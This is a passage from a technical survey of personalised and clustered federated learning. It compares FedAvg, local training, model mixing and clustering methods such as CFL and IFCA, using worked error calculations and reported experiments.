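FedAvg's guarantee matches the lower bound when $R^2$ is below $m/N$, and local training's guarantee matches it when $R^2$ is above $m/N$. One of the two simplest methods is therefore always rate-optimal, meaning that no other method can reduce the worst-case error by more than a constant factor. The threshold $m/N$ is one divided by the average number of examples per client, so it depends on how much data each client holds, not on how many clients there are. With 20 scores per client, the threshold is 0.05. If every client collected twice as many scores, sharing would stop helping at half the amount of disagreement.

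The proof assumes that the loss is bounded, smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate) and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so each client has exactly one best model). Logistic regression can meet these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. The lower bound also requires clients to hold similar amounts of data. Chen and colleagues' worst case is a logistic regression in which all clients draw inputs from the same distribution but have different coefficients, which is concept shift without covariate shift.

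Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, reach the same kind of threshold by calculating errors exactly. Their clients' true means have variance 1, and each sample has noise variance 10. Three clients with 5 samples each have an error of 2 alone and 1.33 if they pool. With 25 samples each, the errors are 0.4 alone and 0.8 pooled. The two errors are equal at 10 samples each, which is the noise variance divided by the variance between clients.

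In their example with unequal amounts of data, two clients have 5 samples each and a third has 25. The small clients' error is 2 if each trains alone, 1.5 if they pool with each other and 1.55 if all three pool. The large client's error is 0.40 alone and 0.41 in the three-way pool. The only stable arrangement is for the small clients to pool and the large one to train alone, so one federation can contain clients on both sides of the threshold.

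### What "rate-optimal" leaves out

Chen and colleagues advise running both FedAvg and purely local training and deploying whichever has the lower test error. This requires labelled test data but no estimate of $R^2$. They add that this is only a starting point, because their notion of optimality ignores constant factors and considers only the worst case.

At $\delta^2=0.2$, local training has an error of 0.05, which is rate-optimal in the worst case, but when clients form groups and know which group they belong to, they reach 0.001. This is consistent with the theorem because its lower bound is for the worst case over all arrangements of clients with the same $R^2$. These include arrangements in which no two clients agree, where a method that exploits groups has no such advantage.

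A low average error can also hide a large error for one client. Suppose 99 of the 100 clients have the same true mean and one differs from them by 1. Then $R^2$ is about 0.01, well below the threshold, and the global mean's average error of 0.010 is a fifth of the local error. But the error for the client that differs is 0.98, compared with 0.05 if it used only its own data. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a separate version of the theorem for individual clients, in which $R^2$ bounds every client's distance from the centre. A server that follows their advice should compare the two methods for each client as well as on average.

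### Mixing the local and the global estimate

A client does not have to choose between the two estimates, since it can take a weighted average of them. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, work out how well this does for a single mean. Let $e_0$ be the error of the local mean and $e_1$ the error of a second mean calculated from other clients' data. Giving the second mean weight $\alpha$ produces the error

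$$e_\alpha=(1-\alpha)^2e_0+\alpha^2e_1,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \alpha^\star=\frac{e_0}{e_0+e_1}.$$

At $\alpha^\star$ the error is $(1-\alpha^\star)\,e_0$. Since $\alpha^\star$ is positive unless the local mean has no noise, a small amount of sharing reduces the error however much the clients disagree.

At $\delta^2=0.05$, both errors are about 0.05, so the best weight is one half and the error falls to 0.025. At $\delta^2=0.2$, the best weight is 0.2 and the error is 0.040. The best mixture at most halves the error of the better estimate, and only when the two errors are equal. The threshold theorem does not capture constant factors like this one.

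Grimberg and colleagues show that sharing with any weight above $2\alpha^\star$ is worse than working alone. At $\delta^2=0.2$ that limit is 0.4, and equal weights would give an error of 0.063. The best weight depends on how much the clients disagree, which they have to estimate. *ADEPT* (2024) likewise finds that, for personalised generative models, collaboration always helps if the variance between clients is estimated accurately, but may be worse than none if it is not.

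With 100 clients, the server can estimate $\delta^2$ fairly easily. The clients' local means have variance $\delta^2+0.05$, so the server can compute that variance and subtract the known 0.05. When $\delta^2=0.05$, the estimate is typically off by about 0.012, which barely changes the error of the mixture. With only two or three clients, the estimate would be less accurate.

For models with many parameters, a penalty can play the part of the weight. The clients jointly minimise

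$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big(F_i(w_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_i-w_g\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $F_i$ is client $i$'s average loss, $w_i$ is the model it keeps and $w_g$ is a global model. This is the FedProx penalty, except that each client keeps its own model. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the clients train almost independently, and a very large $\lambda$ forces them all to use $w_g$. If the loss is half the squared error, the solution in the example is exactly a weighted average, with weight $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on the global mean.

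Chen and colleagues suspected, but could not prove, that this method is rate-optimal at every level of disagreement. *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves it, again for smooth and strongly convex losses. With $n$ examples per client and a suitable $\lambda$, every client's error is at most of order $1/N+\min(R^2,1/n)$.

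Their recipe for $\lambda$ only crudely approximates the best weight. In the example, it requires $\lambda$ to be at least 63 when $\delta^2$ is 0.05 or less, which puts over 98% of the weight on the global mean. Just above 0.05, it requires $\lambda$ to be at most 1, which puts at most half the weight there. The best value at the threshold is about 1. Both settings have the optimal rate, but the larger one loses almost all the gain from mixing. Yu and colleagues also show that a smaller $\lambda$ can reduce the number of communication rounds, which favours the smaller of two equally accurate settings.

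### Guessing which group a client belongs to

Mixing treats all other clients alike, although half of them share the client's true mean. If the groups are unknown, the server can guess them. In the example, it can sort clients by the sign of their local mean and then average within each cluster.

A local mean has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05}=0.22$. At $\delta^2=0.05$, $\delta$ is also 0.22, so a client's mean has the wrong sign when noise shifts it by more than one standard error in the wrong direction, which happens to 16% of clients. These clients receive an estimate of about $-0.26$ when their true mean is $+0.22$, or the reverse, so each has a squared error of about 0.23. They account for 0.037 of the total error of 0.039. Clustering has a lower error than working alone here, but mixing has a lower error still, at 0.025.

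At $\delta^2=0.2$, $\delta$ is two standard errors, and only 2.3% of clients end up in the wrong cluster. Clustering's error falls to 0.019, less than half that of mixing. The two methods have equal error near $\delta^2=0.10$, where the groups' means are about 2.8 standard errors apart. In this example, clustering beats mixing only when the distance between groups is large compared with the noise in each client's own estimate.

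Recruiting more clients would make the cluster averages more precise, but 16% of the clients would still have the wrong sign. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) proves a general version of this limit for clusters with Gaussian noise. In the worst case, the share of wrongly assigned points is at least about $\exp(-D^2/8s^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between cluster centres and $s$ is the noise. The number of points does not appear in the exponent. Collecting more data per client helps because it reduces $s$. With 80 scores instead of 20, only 2.3% of clients would be misplaced at $\delta^2=0.05$.

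Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two-component Gaussian Mixture Model*, gives the separation needed to assign every point correctly. With $m$ points in $p$ dimensions, noise variance $s^2$ in each dimension and centres $2\delta$ apart, the threshold for large $m$ is

$$\delta^2=s^2\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{2p}{m\log m}}\right)\log m.$$

For the 100 clients, this is about 0.46, roughly nine times the value at which the global and local means tie.

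However, estimating a single number is an unfavourable case for clustering. Suppose each client estimates 1,000 numbers, each with the same noise as before. Its local error is then $1{,}000\times0.05=50$, but Ndaoud's threshold rises only to 0.76, because all 1,000 numbers help identify the client's group. At $\delta^2=5$, the global mean has an error of 5.5 and correct clusters have an error of 1. FedAvg is rate-optimal at this point, because global and local training now tie at $\delta^2\approx50$, but clustering would cut its error more than fivefold.

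This gain depends on all the numbers dividing the clients in the same way. She, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Range Penalization*, study linear models in which every coefficient may group the clients differently, so that what the server learns about one coefficient does not help it with the next. If the clients disagree on $J$ of $p$ coefficients, the prediction error of any method is at least of order

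$$Jm+p+J\log(ep/J),$$

even if each of the $J$ coefficients takes only a few distinct values. One might expect a cost of order $J$, for estimating those few values. Instead, the term $Jm$ is as large as the cost of estimating a separate value for every client, because the method must also work out which client has which value. The example with a single number has $J=1$, and at $\delta^2=0.05$ clustering indeed saves less than a quarter of the local error.

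Clustering must also handle clients that send false data. Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi (2025), in *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, consider $k$ groups of equal size and an adversary who controls $c$ clients for every $k$ honest ones. If $c$ exceeds 1, the adversary's clients outnumber each honest group, so the adversary can completely ruin some groups' estimates.

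Their server discards isolated points, clusters the rest and sends out each cluster's median with a rating of its reliability. Each client then mixes the nearest median with its own data, or uses only its own data if the rating is poor. The average error is about $c/k$ times the local error, and no method can get below about $0.2\,c/k$ times the local error. With two groups and one false client in eleven, collaboration therefore removes about 90% of the local error. The proof requires the groups to be more than 13.5 standard errors apart, which in the example means a $\delta^2$ above about 2.3, far above the value at which clustering starts to improve accuracy.

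### Clients who differ within their group

Real groups are rarely uniform. Suppose that each client's true mean also deviates from its group's centre by a random amount with variance $\tau^2$. Even when group membership is known perfectly, the group's average then has an error of about $\tau^2+0.001$, because it differs from each member's true mean by that member's deviation. The threshold theorem also applies within a group, so working alone is as good as using the group's average once $\tau^2$ reaches 0.05, and better beyond that.

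Clustering loses its advantage over local training sooner when the groups must be guessed. At $\delta^2=0.2$, clustering by sign has the same error as local training when $\tau^2$ is about 0.025. At $\tau^2=0.05$, it puts 8% of clients in the wrong cluster, and its error is about 0.073, compared with 0.05 for local training.

More data from other clients does not remove the error caused by differences between clients that share a model. *Robust Clustered Federated Learning for Heterogeneous High-dimensional Data* (2025) bounds the error of a clustered method by the sum of three terms. The optimisation error vanishes with more rounds and the statistical error shrinks with more data, but the term for differences within groups remains.

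A client can still reduce its error by mixing its own estimate with its group's. At $\tau^2=0.05$, weighting the local mean and the known group's mean equally gives an error of about 0.025, half that of either alone. *Personalized Federated Learning with Multiple Known Clusters* (2022) proves that, when the clusters are known, the best estimator of this kind is never worse than a single global model or purely local training.

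Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Topology Compatibility Enables Personalization in Decentralized Learning*, find that such gains can survive small differences within groups. Their clients exchange parameters with neighbours in a network instead of through a server. Under suitable conditions, clients with matching data and matching positions in the network settle on similar models. These models have a lower average error than both local training and the best single model. Small mismatches reduce the guaranteed gain at most in proportion to their size. In simulations with 14 clients in four groups, average error stayed below both alternatives in all 120 mismatched configurations tested.

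### Choosing collaborators during training

With fixed groups, a client shares with the same others in every round, although noise and disagreement matter at different times. Early in training, a client's model is so far from its optimum that sharing even with a client that has a different labelling rule can improve it. Near the optimum, only sharing with very similar clients can help.

Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients*, turn this into a rule. Client $i$ updates its model with a weighted sum of gradients that other clients compute at client $i$'s parameters. Client $k$'s weight increases with

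$$r_{ik}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lVert\nabla F_k-\nabla F_i\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla F_i\rVert^2}\right),$$

where both gradients are taken at client $i$'s current parameters. Client $k$ is ignored if its gradient differs from client $i$'s by more than the length of client $i$'s own gradient.

In the example, suppose a client with true mean $+\delta$ starts from a very low estimate. The gradients of the two groups always differ by $2\delta$, while the size of the client's own gradient is the distance from its estimate to $+\delta$. The client therefore uses the other group's gradients until its estimate reaches $-\delta$, and then only those of its own group. If clients also differ within the group, it eventually stops using their gradients too and trains alone. In practice, clients must estimate the gradients from extra batches of data, so the choice is less exact.

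Philippenko and colleagues compared the method with FedAvg and local training on medical datasets and on image datasets divided among 20 clients. On CIFAR-10 it reached 64.2% test accuracy, compared with 59.0% for local training and 30.8% for FedAvg. On a heart-disease dataset it was level with local training (82.3% and 82.1%), and FedAvg scored 75.2%. Local models on CIFAR-10 scored 75.2% on their training data, 16 points more than on test data, which is a sign of high variance. The gain over local training was large only where local training overfitted. The method can require a lot of computation, because each client may have to compute a gradient for every other client's model, up to 400 gradients per step with 20 clients.

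### Why a smaller train–test gap can come with a larger error

FedAvg had no such gap on CIFAR-10, scoring 30.1% on the training data and 30.8% on the test data. Its test accuracy was still far lower than the other method's.

The train–test gap, or generalisation error, is a model's loss on new data minus its loss on the data it was trained on. Conflicting labels raise both losses by the same amount, the error floor, so the floor cancels out of the gap.

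The mean-estimation example shows this in numbers. Here the loss is the squared distance from individual scores, which is about 1 even for a perfect estimate. At $\delta^2=0.2$:

| Estimate | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 1.1995 | 1.2005 | 0.001 |
| Local mean | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.1 |

The global mean's gap is a hundred times smaller, but its test loss is higher. Changing $\delta$ would change both its losses but leave the gap at 0.001.

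This explains why a result by Kavian, Chor and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning*, does not contradict the error floor. Each client trains a support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, and a server averages the models once. The paper proves upper bounds on the gap that shrink as the clients' data become more different, and the measured gaps shrank too. When a client's inputs all lie in one small region, its model depends less on which examples it happened to draw than when the inputs come from several distant regions.

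Kavian and colleagues warn that the training loss may rise by more than the gap falls, as it did in their synthetic-data experiment. In their image experiments, the clients held different digits or classes but labelled any given image the same way, so there were no conflicting labels to create a floor.

The result also depends on when training stops. When Kavian and colleagues trained everyone for the same number of rounds, the gap shrank as the clients' label frequencies diverged. When they instead trained until the training error fell to a fixed level, more heterogeneous clients needed more rounds, and the gap grew.

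## Hard clustering: one model for each group of clients

A server that knows which clients share a labelling rule can remove the error floor by running FedAvg separately within each group. The hard part is finding the groups, which the server has to infer from the direction of clients' updates, the loss of several candidate models on their data, the parameters of models they trained alone, or a short summary of their data. These signals differ in how much traffic they cause and how much data each client needs before they become reliable.

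### Splitting clients by the direction of their updates

Clustered Federated Learning (CFL), by Sattler and colleagues, starts with an ordinary FedAvg model and splits the clients only if that model does not suit all of them. When the average loss stops falling, clients that no single model can suit still have opposing gradients, and CFL uses these to separate them.

1. The clients train one model with FedAvg until the length of their average update falls below a threshold $\varepsilon_1$.
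2. The server checks the longest individual update. If it is shorter than a threshold $\varepsilon_2$, the model suits every client and the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise, the server computes the cosine similarity between the updates $\Delta\theta_i$ and $\Delta\theta_j$ of every pair of clients,
$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\langle\Delta\theta_i,\Delta\theta_j\rangle}{\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta_j\rVert},$$
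which is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposite.
4. The server joins the most similar pair of clients, then the next most similar, and so on until only two clusters remain. This makes the highest similarity between clients in different clusters as low as possible.
5. Each cluster continues training from the shared model, and the server repeats the procedure within it.

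A split is correct if no group has clients on both sides, and $K-1$ correct splits separate $K$ groups. In the earlier example of disputed scans, the two groups' gradients have opposite signs, so two clients have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and $-1$ otherwise.

Real clients hold few examples, so their gradients deviate from their group's true gradient. Let $\gamma$ be the length of this deviation divided by the length of the true gradient, and suppose it is below 1. A client's gradient then points at most $\arcsin\gamma$ away from its group's, and two clients from the same group are at most $2\arcsin\gamma$ apart. Because the groups' weighted gradients add up to zero, there is always a way to divide $K$ groups into two sets whose gradients are at least $180^\circ/(K-1)$ apart. Noise can narrow this angle by $2\arcsin\gamma$. The split is certain to be correct if the angle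 within groups stays below the angle between the two sets, which means

$$\arcsin\gamma<\frac{180^\circ}{4(K-1)}.$$

This allows $\gamma$ to reach 0.71 for two groups, 0.26 for four and 0.09 for ten. These are worst-case limits. Sattler and colleagues simulated random gradients in 100 dimensions with three clients per group. The split was almost always correct with more than ten groups, even when some clients' noise was longer than the true gradient.

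They then tested CFL on 20 clients in four groups, with a different pair of labels swapped in each group. The first split was correct with as few as 20 images per client on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it took about 500. About ten rounds of training were enough on both, so the model does not have to reach an exact stationary point. The updates from ordinary local training separated the groups better than full gradients did, so clients only have to send what FedAvg already requires.

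In a harder version on CIFAR-10, each group shuffled all ten labels in its own random way. FedAvg's accuracy stalled at about 20% after 50 rounds. The server split the clients at rounds 50, 100 and 150, and accuracy ended close to 60%. CFL also helped when clients had no obvious conflict. Twenty clients each held news articles on one of four topics and trained a next-word predictor. CFL lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 43 to below 36, while FedAvg stayed at 42. CFL probably helped because a two-layer network was too small to model all four topics well.

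The server has the unsplit model before it splits the clients, so it can return to that model if the split lowers accuracy. Sattler and colleagues conclude from this that CFL always does at least as well as FedAvg. Their conclusion depends on the clients having enough held-out data to detect the drop, and the training rounds spent on a bad split are still wasted.

CFL's thresholds can also be hard to set. In *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption*, Zuziak, Pellungrini and Rinzivillo (2025) found workable values for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (0.35 and 1.00) but not for CIFAR-10 or two medical image datasets, where CFL often did not split the clients at all. However, their clients differed only in which labels they held and how often, so one model could have fitted nearly all of them and CFL had little reason to split them.

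### Letting each client choose the model with the lowest loss

In *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020) have the clients find their own groups. Their Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA) starts with $K$ models with different parameters, and each round runs as follows.

1. The server sends all $K$ models to the participating clients.
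2. Each client computes the average loss of every model on its own data and chooses the model with the lowest loss.
3. The client trains that model for a few steps and returns it with the number of the model it chose.
4. The server averages the returned models separately for each choice.

In another version, clients return a single gradient instead of a trained model. In both versions, clients choose among models that were themselves trained using earlier choices. If most clients choose correctly, each model moves towards its group's optimum, which makes the next choices easier. If the first choices are poor, the models may never separate.

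The convergence theorem therefore assumes a good start. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between two groups' best parameters. Ghosh and colleagues require the following, up to constant factors:

- Each starting model lies within $\Delta/4$ of the best parameters of its own group.
- Each client has at least $\left(\frac{\Delta^2+\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\right)^2\log m$ examples per round, where $m$ is the number of clients.
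- The smallest group has at least as many examples per round in total as the model has parameters.
- $\Delta$ is larger than the error that remains at the end of training.

The distance of $\Delta/4$ lets clients tell the models apart, because a client's own model is at most $\Delta/4$ from its group's optimum and every other model is at least $3\Delta/4$ away. With inputs of unit variance, the expected loss is $\sigma^2$ plus the squared distance, so the right model's loss is lower by at least $\Delta^2/2$. The client needs enough examples to detect this gap in its average loss. When all the conditions hold, each model's distance to its group's optimum halves every round until its error is close to the best achievable if the groups were known.

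For more general strongly convex losses, the starting models must be within $\frac14\sqrt{\lambda/L}\,\Delta$ of their groups' optima, where $\lambda$ and $L$ are the lowest and highest curvature of the groups' expected losses. If $L$ is 100 times $\lambda$, this distance is $\Delta/40$. The number of examples each client needs grows as $K/\Delta^4$, so halving the distance between the groups' optima multiplies it by 16. With $n$ examples per client, the final error is of order $1/\sqrt{mn}+1/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The $1/\sqrt{mn}$ term would remain even if each client's group were known.

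The proof also assumes that every client takes part and uses fresh data in each round. In their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues reused data across rounds, and only a tenth of the clients took part in each CIFAR-10 round. They rotated MNIST images by four angles and CIFAR-10 images by two, with one angle per client, and gave IFCA the correct $K$.

| Dataset | Clients | Images per client | IFCA | One global model | Purely local training |
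|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 4,800 | 50 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Rotated MNIST | 2,400 | 100 | 95.1% | 88.7% | 73.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | 1,200 | 200 | 95.3% | 89.7% | 80.1% |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | 200 | 500 | 81.5% | 77.9% | 34.0% |

On rotated MNIST, IFCA's lead over local training shrinks from 31 to 15 points as the data per client quadruples. Its lead over the global model is 4 to 7 points. Rotating the images creates hardly any contradictory labels, so the lead over the global model is little evidence of how well IFCA handles clients who label the same data differently.

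Armacki, Bajovic and colleagues (2022), in *A One-shot Framework for Distributed Clustered Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*, tested IFCA on a direct conflict. Each of 100 clients held two images of the digit 1 and two of the digit 2, and half the clients gave them the opposite labels to the other half. The clients trained logistic regression classifiers, and IFCA's accuracy depended heavily on where it started:

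| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate models, groups known | 98% |
| IFCA, started from those models plus noise of variance 1 | 94% |
| IFCA, started from those models plus noise of variance 4 | 83% |
| IFCA, started at random | 65% |
| Purely local training | 83% |

From a random start, IFCA did 18 points worse than clients that trained alone on four images. A good start isn't available in practice, because it requires already knowing roughly the models that IFCA is supposed to find.

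Random starting models can also leave clusters empty. If one model has the lowest loss for every client, all clients train it and the others never improve. In *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning*, Harshvardhan, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2022) found that clusters empty early in training stayed empty. Ghosh and colleagues recommend several random starts, each of which requires another training run. In their simulations on linear models, they counted IFCA as successful if at least one of ten starts led to the right parameters.

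### Comparing models that clients trained alone

The server can also group clients by the parameters of their locally trained models. The standard tool is k-means, which places $K$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues, 2026) describes FeSEM as running both steps once on the clients' parameters in every communication round. Unlike in IFCA, the server assigns clients to clusters, so each client needs only its own cluster's model.

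The distance between two neural networks' parameters is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ if the networks started from different random parameters. Such networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different parameters, so clients should start from a shared model.

Armacki and colleagues reduce the exchange to a single round. Each client trains until it has minimised its own loss and sends its model to the server. The server clusters the models, averages each cluster and returns the averages. For strongly convex problems, the result has the same order of error as pooling each group's data, provided the number of examples per client satisfies

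$$\frac{n}{\log n}>\frac{16M\alpha^2}{D^2}.$$

Here $D$ is the smallest distance between two groups' best parameters, and $M$ measures the difficulty of the learning problem. The clustering algorithm needs the centres to be more than $\alpha$ times as far apart as any client is from its own centre. Halving $D$ therefore requires roughly four times as much data per client. The method does not need starting models.

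The server can use k-means if it knows $K$. Otherwise it can use convex clustering, which gives each client its own centre and penalises the distances between centres, so that nearby centres merge. In a regression test with ten groups, k-means matched averaging with known groups at every sample size, whereas convex clustering needed about 400 examples per client to do so. On the digits with opposite labels, one round with k-means reached 91% accuracy, compared with 83% for local training and 65% for randomly started IFCA.

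These guarantees do not extend to neural networks, because averaging fully trained networks can produce a poor model. A server can instead use the local models only to find the clusters, then run FedAvg within each one.

Harshvardhan and colleagues combine this with repeated correction in their Successive Refine Federated Clustering Algorithm (SR-FCA), which does not need $K$.

1. Each client trains alone, and the server links two clients if the distance between their models is at most $\lambda$.
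2. The server forms clusters from the links and drops any cluster with fewer than $t$ clients.
3. Each cluster trains a shared model. For every parameter, the server discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, so a few misplaced clients have little influence.
4. Each client moves to the cluster whose model is closest to its own.
5. The server merges clusters whose models are within $\lambda$ of each other and repeats steps 3 to 5 once or twice.

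The distance $\lambda$ must be larger than the distance between the best models of any two clients in the same group and smaller than the distance between those of any two clients in different groups. A server that doesn't know $K$ therefore has to tune $\lambda$ instead. However, SR-FCA allows clients in the same group to differ slightly, whereas IFCA's theory assumes they have identical distributions.

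SR-FCA's theory also requires less separation between groups. With $n$ examples per client, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the required distance shrinks as $1/n$ for SR-FCA and as $1/n^{1/5}$ for IFCA. For 1,000 examples per client, these are 0.001 and 0.25. However, SR-FCA's cluster models are less accurate, because their error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, compared with $1/n$ for IFCA from a good start.

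### Clustering early and clustering encrypted summaries

CFL trains a compromise model for many rounds before it splits the clients. One-Shot Clustered Federated Learning (OCFL), by Zuziak and colleagues, tries to cluster them as soon as the groups become visible. In every round, it calculates the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of updates and combines the distances into a "temperature", equal to half their root mean square. When the temperature first rises, the server clusters the clients once and trains each cluster separately from then on. The server can use a density-based algorithm such as HDBSCAN, which looks for crowded regions and does not need $K$.

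Zuziak and colleagues prove a condition under which clustering succeeds in a given round. If each client's noise is at most a fraction $\rho\le\frac12$ of its group's true update, two clients from the same group have a cosine distance of at most $8\rho^2$. Two clients from different groups have a distance of at least $B-4\rho$, where $B$ is the smallest distance between the groups' true updates. If those true updates are at right angles, $B=1$, and clients from the same group are always closer than clients from different groups when $\rho$ is below 0.18. The theorem does not guarantee that the temperature first rises in a round that meets this condition.

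The algorithm recovered the groups well in simulations with 15 and 30 clients. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the clusters match the true groups and about 0 if they are no better than chance, averaged between 0.92 and 0.98 on MNIST and between 0.59 and 0.88 on CIFAR-10 with HDBSCAN. However, the clients differed only in their label frequencies, so the results don't show whether the algorithm works when clients label the same data differently. The simulations also required every HDBSCAN cluster to contain at least 20% of the clients, which rules out more than five clusters.

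All these methods except IFCA require the server to see each client's update or model. This conflicts with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the clients' updates because an individual update can leak information about that client's data. Sattler and colleagues suggest that clients agree on a secret reordering of the parameters and apply it before sending their updates. Reordering changes neither the lengths of the updates nor the angles between them, so CFL works as before, and the clients undo the reordering when they receive the average.

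FLAMECHE, a method by Ben Ali, Péninou and colleagues, clusters clients by a summary of their data instead of comparing their updates. The server never needs access to the unencrypted summary.

1. All clients create the same network with random parameters, using a shared random seed, and remove its last layer.
2. Each client passes its images through the network and averages the outputs separately for each label. It does this once, without training the network.
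3. In each round, the server sends $K$ centres, and each client chooses the one whose direction is closest to its summary.
4. The client returns its choice and, the first time it takes part, its encrypted summary.
5. The server adds up the encrypted summaries in each cluster to obtain the new centres.

The server only has to add encrypted numbers, which takes little computation with common encryption schemes. Comparing them would take far more, so the clients do the comparisons. Each client's choice of cluster is still visible to the server, and someone still has to set $K$.

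Grouping the averages by label should make swapped labels visible. If a client swaps 1 and 7, its average for label 1 comes from pictures of 7s, so its summary differs from that of a client with the usual labels. The eigenvalue summary discussed earlier does not show such swaps.

### What each method sends

The extra cost of clustering over FedAvg depends on what the server or the clients have to compare.

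| Method | Sent to each client per round | Returned by each client | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | One model | One model | None |
| CFL | One model | One model | Extra rounds before each split; comparison of all pairs on the server |
| IFCA | $K$ models | One model and its number | $K$ loss calculations on each client |
| FeSEM | One model | One model | Comparison with $K$ centres on the server |
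| One-shot averaging | One model, once | One model, once | Complete local training first |
| SR-FCA | One model | One model | Comparison of all pairs of local models |
| FLAMECHE | One model and $K$ short vectors | One model, a cluster number and, once, a short vector | Encryption of the vector |

With six clusters, an IFCA client transfers seven models per round instead of two. In theory, the number of rounds IFCA needs is also inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the clients, so ten equal groups would need five times as many rounds as two. Slow phones add further delay because each must evaluate every model before it starts training.

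Comparing all pairs of clients needs no extra traffic if the server can use the parameters, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, reaching about 50 million for ten thousand clients. For neural networks, Harshvardhan and colleagues use a different distance in SR-FCA, which averages the loss of client $i$'s model on client $j$'s data and the loss of client $j$'s model on client $i$'s data. If the data stay on the clients, each of 100 clients has to receive and evaluate up to 99 models before training in clusters can begin.

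FLAMECHE's summary has one average vector per label, which comes to 840 numbers for a small network such as LeNet-5 with ten labels. A client that lacks some labels has to fill in the gaps in its summary.

### Swapped labels in six groups

Ben Ali and colleagues (2024) compared two of these approaches on their six groups of clients with swapped labels. The first was IFCA with six starting models. The second was a server-side method that trains one FedAvg model for some rounds, applies k-means once to the clients' parameters, and then runs FedAvg within each cluster. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

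| Dataset | One global model | IFCA | K-means on parameters | Oracle per group | Adjusted Rand index, IFCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75.2% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 92.2% | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.0% | 76.9% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 0.81 |
| KMNIST | 72.2% | 76.5% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 0.54 |

K-means found the six groups exactly on all three datasets and came within two points of the oracle. IFCA's clusters were imperfect, but it still improved on the global model by four to nine points. It merged some groups but never split one. The scores match those expected if one cluster contained two groups on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and three on KMNIST.

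This also explains most of IFCA's gap to the oracle. Two merged groups disagree on three classes if their swaps share a class and on four otherwise, so a single model must get 15 to 20% of their images wrong. The two groups make up a third of the clients, so the errors account for five to seven points of the roughly eight-point gap in average accuracy. The remaining clients had models without conflicting labels, which is why imperfect clusters still helped.

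Ben Ali and colleagues attribute IFCA's weaker clusters to its random initial assignment and to clients that change cluster late, when few rounds remain to improve the models. When they replaced the random assignment with a partly informed one, such as an expert might supply, IFCA's results came close to those of k-means.

Finding the right groups did not always improve accuracy. When the groups differed only in stroke thickness, k-means separated the MNIST clients perfectly but reached 86.4% accuracy, below the global model's 87.9%. IFCA put all the clients into one cluster and scored 80.3%, probably because its shared model trained with all clients for fewer rounds than FedAvg's. When the groups differed in label frequencies, both methods recovered the groups exactly on MNIST, but k-means beat the global model by 0.3 points and IFCA trailed it by three.

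### Too few or too many clusters

If $K$ is smaller than the number of groups, some clients with conflicting labels must share a model, and the error floor returns within their cluster. Ben Ali and colleagues varied $K$ for k-means on the MNIST clients with swapped labels. Accuracy was close to FedAvg's with very few clusters, rose as $K$ approached six, and then levelled off.

Extra clusters were probably harmless because the clients held plenty of data. Each group has eight clients with 1,000 images each, so even half a group has 4,000 images. Splitting up clients who agree does more harm when it takes away data they need. In another experiment in the same study, the clients had the same kinds of images and labels but different amounts of data. K-means with four clusters reached 92.1% on MNIST, compared with 95.7% for one global model.

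Harshvardhan and colleagues found a similar loss on dialogue from Shakespeare's plays, where each client held one character's lines and the model predicted the next letter. They did not know the number of groups, so they ran IFCA with three, four and five clusters. Its average accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 47.0% for a single global model, and with five clusters it left two empty. SR-FCA put all the clients into one cluster and reached 47.7%. But on handwriting from 50 people, SR-FCA reached 84.9% and IFCA 83.0%, both above the global model's 82.0%.

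It is therefore safer to overestimate $K$ when clients have strongly conflicting labels and plenty of data, and to underestimate it when they mostly agree or have little data. A server can try several values and compare accuracy on held-out local data, but it must repeat the clustering and training for each one. CFL reduces this problem by testing whether clients are incongruent before each split, although its thresholds also need tuning.

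### Too few examples per client

Even with a suitable $K$, the server can misplace clients that have too little data to identify their group. The amount needed varies with the task, and CFL needed 20 images on MNIST but 500 on CIFAR-10. As in the mean-estimation example, recruiting more clients does not solve the problem.

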